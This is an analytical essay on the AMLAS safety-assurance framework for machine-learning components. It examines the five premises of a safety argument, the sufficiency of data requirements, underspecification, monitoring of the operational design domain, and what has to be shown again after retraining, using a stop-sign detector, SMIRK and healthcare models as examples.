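A stop-sign detector can be unsafe even if its datasets meet every data requirement. Hawkins and colleagues accept in AMLAS that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will satisfy its safety requirements. Evidence about data therefore supports a safety claim only as part of a larger argument.

### The argument in five premises

| | Premise | AMLAS claim | Main evidence |
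|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model safety requirements capture the allocated ones | G2.3 | Expert review and simulation |
| 2 | The data requirements are sufficient | G3.2 | Justification report |
| 3 | The datasets satisfy the data requirements | G3.3 | Dataset checks and the data generation log |
| 4 | The trained model meets its requirements on independent data | G5.1 | Verification results |
| 5 | Operation stays within the conditions assumed | G6.4 | Monitoring in service |

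The conclusion is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in service. (The diagram in the 2025 journal version of AMLAS labels sufficiency and satisfaction G2.2 and G2.3, which are also the labels of two other claims, so it is safer to go by the wording.)

G3.2 and G3.3 show at most that a good model is possible, and the conclusion seems to follow from the other three premises without them. The argument still needs evidence that the verification data are relevant and correctly labelled, because a test result means little otherwise. The case for dropping this requirement is stronger for the development data.

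### Whether the model safety requirements capture the hazard

The main objection to the first premise is that a requirement may no longer cover the hazard once engineers restate it as a metric, and no later step in the argument would reveal this. Engineers may also never write the requirement at all. In the 2026 analysis of hands-off driving by Abbaspour and colleagues, the ISO 26262 rating alone would have given no one a reason to write a model safety requirement about misjudged roads, or a corresponding data requirement.

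Paterson and colleagues suggest simulating a system that meets the model safety requirements and observing what happens, which the team can do before training a model. For example, a simulated detector could meet a requirement of 95% recall by always missing one stop sign in twenty and detecting the rest. If the simulated car then drives through one junction in twenty without stopping, the requirement is too weak. The team should simulate the most dangerous pattern of errors that the requirement permits, because it does not yet know which pattern the real model will have. However, the simulation can only show hazards that its builders included.

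### What "sufficient" has to mean

Under G3.2, the data requirements must be sufficient "to ensure it is possible" to create a satisfactory model. There are at least three ways to read this:

| Reading | Claim | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some dataset that meets the requirements allows an adequate model | One successful project |
| Strict | Every dataset that meets the requirements allows an adequate model | Several datasets that different teams built to the same requirements |
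| Very strict | Every model that passes its tests after training on such a dataset is adequate | Probably nothing available today |

The weak reading requires so little that "at least 10,000 images" would satisfy it, because some collection of 10,000 images is good enough. A safety argument needs the strict reading. AMLAS does not claim the very strict reading, under which a team would not need to consider which model it had trained.

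#### Circular evidence of sufficiency

Judging the data requirements by whether the model passes its test can be circular. The requirements for the stop-sign detector (DR1 to DR5) leave out distance, so every sign in all three datasets could be within 30 metres. If the model then passed, the team might conclude that the requirements were sufficient, but the test could not have revealed the omission, because the test data had the same gap as the training data.

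The National Academies report recommends that the team responsible for verification write its own data requirements. According to the report, agreement between independent teams is an important sign that the requirements are valid. Disagreement may be even more useful. Two teams can easily overlook the same condition and still agree, but a condition that only one team lists needs an explanation.

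A team can also use a learning curve to predict a test result, then check the prediction against the measured result. If the team predicts a 5% miss rate in fog with 8,000 images and the model misses 12%, part of the team's account of the data is wrong.

The most direct way to check whether data requirements are sufficient is to build several datasets that meet them and train a detector on each. Suppose four of the detectors have a recall of about 96%, but the fifth has 91% because nearly all the foggy images in its dataset show light fog. The requirements are then insufficient on the strict reading, and the team knows it has to specify fog density. Few teams have the resources to collect five full datasets, but they could collect several sets of data for one or two dangerous conditions.

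None of these checks fully justifies G3.2. Paterson and colleagues list open questions about AMLAS, including how to justify the desired data properties from a safety perspective.

### What "satisfied" can leave out

AMLAS allows a dataset to depart from its requirements if the team justifies each discrepancy, which is reasonable because complete data are impossible for most practical systems. But a justification such as "fog at night is too expensive to film" only explains why the data are missing. It is not evidence that the detector works in fog at night. The team has to narrow the safety claim, for example by excluding those conditions from the ODD, or find other evidence.

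It is also unclear whether each dataset has to meet a requirement separately. SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system, had a requirement for images of all types of pedestrian in its ODD. Borg and colleagues had eight pedestrian characters and put three in the development data, two in the internal test data and three in the verification data, so only the three datasets together cover all eight.

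This split kept the tests independent, but it also hid an important weakness from the developers. The safety cage's trouble with the construction worker showed up only in the verification data. On the internal test data, adding the cage raised missed pedestrians within 50 metres only from 173 to 193. With more characters of each type, the team could have kept the datasets separate and still included every type in all of them.

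### Models that pass the same test but behave differently

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem with relying on test scores. A task is underspecified if the data and training method allow many different models with similar scores, and these models may behave differently in service.

Suppose two stop-sign detectors each have a recall of 96% on verification data in which 1% of the signs are faded. Detector A relies mostly on the sign's shape and finds 90% of the faded signs. Detector B relies mostly on the colour red and finds 30% of the faded signs, but does slightly better on the rest. In a town where 20% of the signs are faded, A would find about 95% of all signs and B about 83%.

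*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that perform similarly on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. The number of such models that can be trained indicates how underspecified the task is, meaning how far it is from having a unique solution. All but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. According to the paper, a model can also do well on unfamiliar data by accident. One good result in a new town is therefore not enough to show that a detector is reliable.

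This problem weakens the inference that the detectors will perform as well in other conditions. The fourth premise is still true, since both detectors reached 96%. Narrowing the ODD and making the verification data cover it better both help.

Developers can also add information about the task, such as whether direction matters. *Predicting is not Understanding* points out that training on rotated images may help a model identify flowers but not traffic signs. A UK "keep left" arrow, for example, can become "keep right" when turned by 90 degrees. The National Academies report suggests testing for shortcuts by changing an image's background and checking whether the model's answer changes.

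Another option is to run all the candidate models on unlabelled road recordings and compare their outputs, since Paterson and colleagues expect several models to meet the safety requirements. If two detectors disagree on 4% of approaches about whether there is a sign, one of them is wrong each time, so the worse one has an error rate of at least 2%. The recordings they disagree on are also good ones to label. Agreement proves much less, because both models may have learned the same shortcut.

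### Whether operation stays within the assumed conditions

A car's software can fail to detect that the car has left its operational design domain (ODD). To estimate how often this detection fails, developers test the software on examples from outside the ODD. The National Academies report explains that this estimate depends on those examples being representative, and that nobody can check the assumptions behind such detectors before deployment.

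Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of stop signs inside the ODD, which is exactly its budget, and 30% outside. If 2% of approaches to stop signs are outside the ODD and the car fails to recognise that it is outside in half of those, the miss rate while the detector is in use is about 0.8%. If the car fails to recognise this in only a tenth of them, the rate is 0.56%, which is still over budget.

Abbaspour and colleagues want the ODD check to be conservative, mainly to avoid wrongly permitting activation. This makes the premise easier to defend, but the feature will not activate on some suitable roads. A conservative check also does not help with changes inside the ODD. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These models are highly sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, which depend on how many of its beds are occupied.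 The mix of patients admitted may therefore change even if the hospital, the disease and the equipment stay the same.

### What two healthcare manufacturers reported

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, asked two manufacturers how AMLAS compared with their own practice. One had a tool that helps radiologists decide whether to recall a patient after a mammogram. The other had a model that identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care. Each took part in three one-hour workshops.

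Both manufacturers judged safety mostly by performance metrics. The mammogram company said that "if the model is more accurate with its binary decision it is safer", but added that safety in the wider system involves more than metrics. Neither wrote explicit safety requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of its data. Both took data from partner healthcare organisations. These data reflect real patients but can leave out people who do not attend.

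The patient-risk company required an area under the curve above 0.80, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who will need unplanned care has more than an 80% chance of scoring higher than one who will not. This does not measure how many patients the model misses at the score the company acts on. The company also required the model to miss no cases linked to extreme events such as death. If the test data contained 30 deaths and the model missed none, this would support only the claim that it misses fewer than about 10% of deaths.

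Both manufacturers agreed that developers should not see the verification data, but the patient-risk company said that extra data might be hard to obtain and that engineers could see safety as additional work. Both thought that software should fill in most of the logs. The mammogram company runs its model on data from each new site and recalibrates it if necessary. It then needs different data from the same site to check the result independently.

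The review concluded that AMLAS was suitable for healthcare with supplementary guidance. This is weak evidence that AMLAS makes products safer, since the review covered only two manufacturers and did not measure outcomes. It was also co-written by employees of two health technology companies and Ibrahim Habli, one of the creators of AMLAS. But the finding that support for the safety claims came mostly from metrics seems credible, because it is unflattering to AMLAS.

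### How much weight the data evidence should carry

One view, which fits AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800, is that process evidence is essential because engineers need to know how a team chose, collected and checked its data. Tests cannot find very rare failures, and a gap in the data can be visible long before it causes an accident. However, nobody has shown how much a given data process reduces failures. Paterson and colleagues say that published studies provide some evidence that AMLAS is applicable, which is a much weaker claim.

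**A safety claim should rest mainly on measured behaviour.** A model's behaviour can harm patients and passengers however well its developers documented the training data. A model trained on a messy dataset may pass a demanding independent test, while one trained on an exemplary dataset may fail. This is the strongest argument against requiring detailed evidence about the development data. But the test also depends on data, so supporters of this view still need evidence about how the verification set was produced. They also have little evidence to offer about conditions too rare to test.

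**Data checks and tests are not enough without monitors and a system that tolerates errors.** The National Academies report finds that learned components have significant error rates, so the system has to allow for their errors. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again. This limits the harm from errors that the data checks and tests did not predict. However, a monitor may need its own data requirements. Borg and colleagues trained SMIRK's monitor, called a safety cage, on the same images as the detector. The cage worked so badly at close range that they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

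The third view seems right for a driverless car, where a single error can kill and nobody may be there to correct it. Engineers still need the other evidence, because they need an error rate to decide how much tolerance to build in, and sound test data to measure that rate. A safety claim can rely more on measured behaviour for a tool whose errors are common enough to count and whose results a clinician checks independently. In both cases, evidence about the verification data matters more than the same amount of evidence about the development data.

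### Expressing and challenging confidence

The 95% confidence in a test result accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that the labels are wrong or that the requirement misses the hazard. If each of the five premises had a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false would be about 23% if they were independent, and up to 25% if they were not. A false premise would not necessarily make the car unsafe, but the argument would no longer support the claim that it was safe. Because these probabilities are mostly judgements, they are more useful for finding the weakest premise than for calculating an overall score.

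A team can instead use words to explain its confidence in a safety case. The notation AMLAS uses has assurance claim points, which mark where a separate confidence argument belongs. For example, the main argument might use a count of foggy images to support completeness, and the confidence argument would explain why the fog labels are reliable. Paterson and colleagues leave some of these arguments out of their diagrams for readability, so a team that copies only the diagrams could easily forget those arguments.

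Reviewers can challenge the case by looking for defeaters, which are claims that would defeat part of the argument if they were true:

| Possible defeater | Premise it threatens | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| A detector can reach the required recall while the car still runs stop signs | Model safety requirements | Simulate the worst permitted errors |
| Another team lists a dangerous condition that the requirements omit | Sufficiency | Compare independent lists |
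| The labels for "heavy fog" mostly show light fog | Satisfaction | Compare them with measured visibility |
| The verification set contains near-copies of training images | Test result | Search for the same signs in both sets |
| Drivers use the feature on roads outside the ODD | Operation | Check position records |

A defeater can weaken the evidence for a claim without making the claim false. For example, near-copies in the verification set make the detector's test result poor evidence, but they do not show that the detector is bad. By contrast, a car that runs stop signs in a trial directly contradicts the safety claim. In either case, the team should record the defeater and its response, and leave the defeater open if they have no good answer. It also helps to agree before testing which observations would make the team withdraw each claim.

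### When to reopen a data requirement

Laher and colleagues could not agree on which AMLAS data property should cover drift, a change over time in the data that a model receives. Drift probably falls under more than one property, because it changes how well the dataset matches the world. A new camera can make old images less relevant, while a new type of sign makes the dataset incomplete. The temporality property in ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest match, but "the data are recent" would be a poor requirement on its own.

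| Signal in service | What to re-examine |
|---|---|
| More driving takes place at night than expected | Representativeness, and the overall miss rate after reweighting |
| The car rejects more images as blurred or dark | Relevance, the camera and the lens |
| Authorities change the design of a sign | Completeness and the labelling rules |
| Novelty alarms cluster in one area | Completeness |
| The detector and the map disagree more often | The images first, since either could be wrong |
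| An incident reveals a new hazard | The allocated and model safety requirements, then the data |

Each signal needs a limit that triggers a review. Suppose a fleet passes mapped stop signs 50,000 times a month and is expected to miss 1% of them. That is 500 misses, with a standard deviation of about 22 if the misses are independent, so 600 would be a clear warning. But if cars pass the same sign 100 times a month, one overgrown hedge hiding that sign could account for the whole increase. The team should count the distinct signs missed as well as the total misses.

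A model can become less safe without any obvious change in its inputs, and not every input change means it has become worse. Paterson and colleagues therefore distinguish online monitoring, which compares performance in use with the safety requirements, from offline monitoring, which looks for wider changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable.

In one reported case, deploying a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed new hazards, and the team had to re-evaluate its hazard analysis. One hazard was that the tool correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. This counts as a success when recall is measured per patient. A natural next step would be to require the model to mark a minimum share of the cancerous tissue. Testing that requirement would take images with the full cancerous area outlined, so collecting more images with the old labels would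 not help.

### What to show again after retraining

Laher and colleagues noted that AMLAS had no stage after deployment and covered monitoring and modification in too little detail. The 2025 version includes a claim about assurance throughout the component's life and applies the deployment stage again to every update. Its authors still list continuous assurance as future work, so teams have to decide for themselves how much of the argument to repeat:

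| Change | What to show again |
|---|---|
| More foggy images in the development data | The new images meet the data requirements, the verification set has no near-copies of them, and the retrained model passes in all conditions |
| A new or stricter data requirement | The requirements are sufficient, and all the relevant datasets satisfy them |
| The same model on a different processor | The model still passes on that processor |
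| The same model in another country | All five premises, starting with the hazards and the ODD |

Paterson and colleagues give the example of moving a model to a different processor, using a lightweight software library that stores the model's parameters at lower precision. They rerun the verification tests on the hardware that will go into the car.

A retrained detector can score better overall and still miss signs that the old one detected. Suppose the old detector missed 40 of 1,000 signs and the new one misses 30. Retraining may have fixed 22 misses and introduced 12 new ones. If nine of the new misses are temporary signs at roadworks, the update could make the car more dangerous there. The team should examine the new misses separately.

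The monitors need checking too. A confidence threshold that suited the old model may reject too many or too few of the new model's detections. If the new training data include construction workers but the safety cage was trained only on the old images, the cage could reject the improved detector's correct detections of workers.
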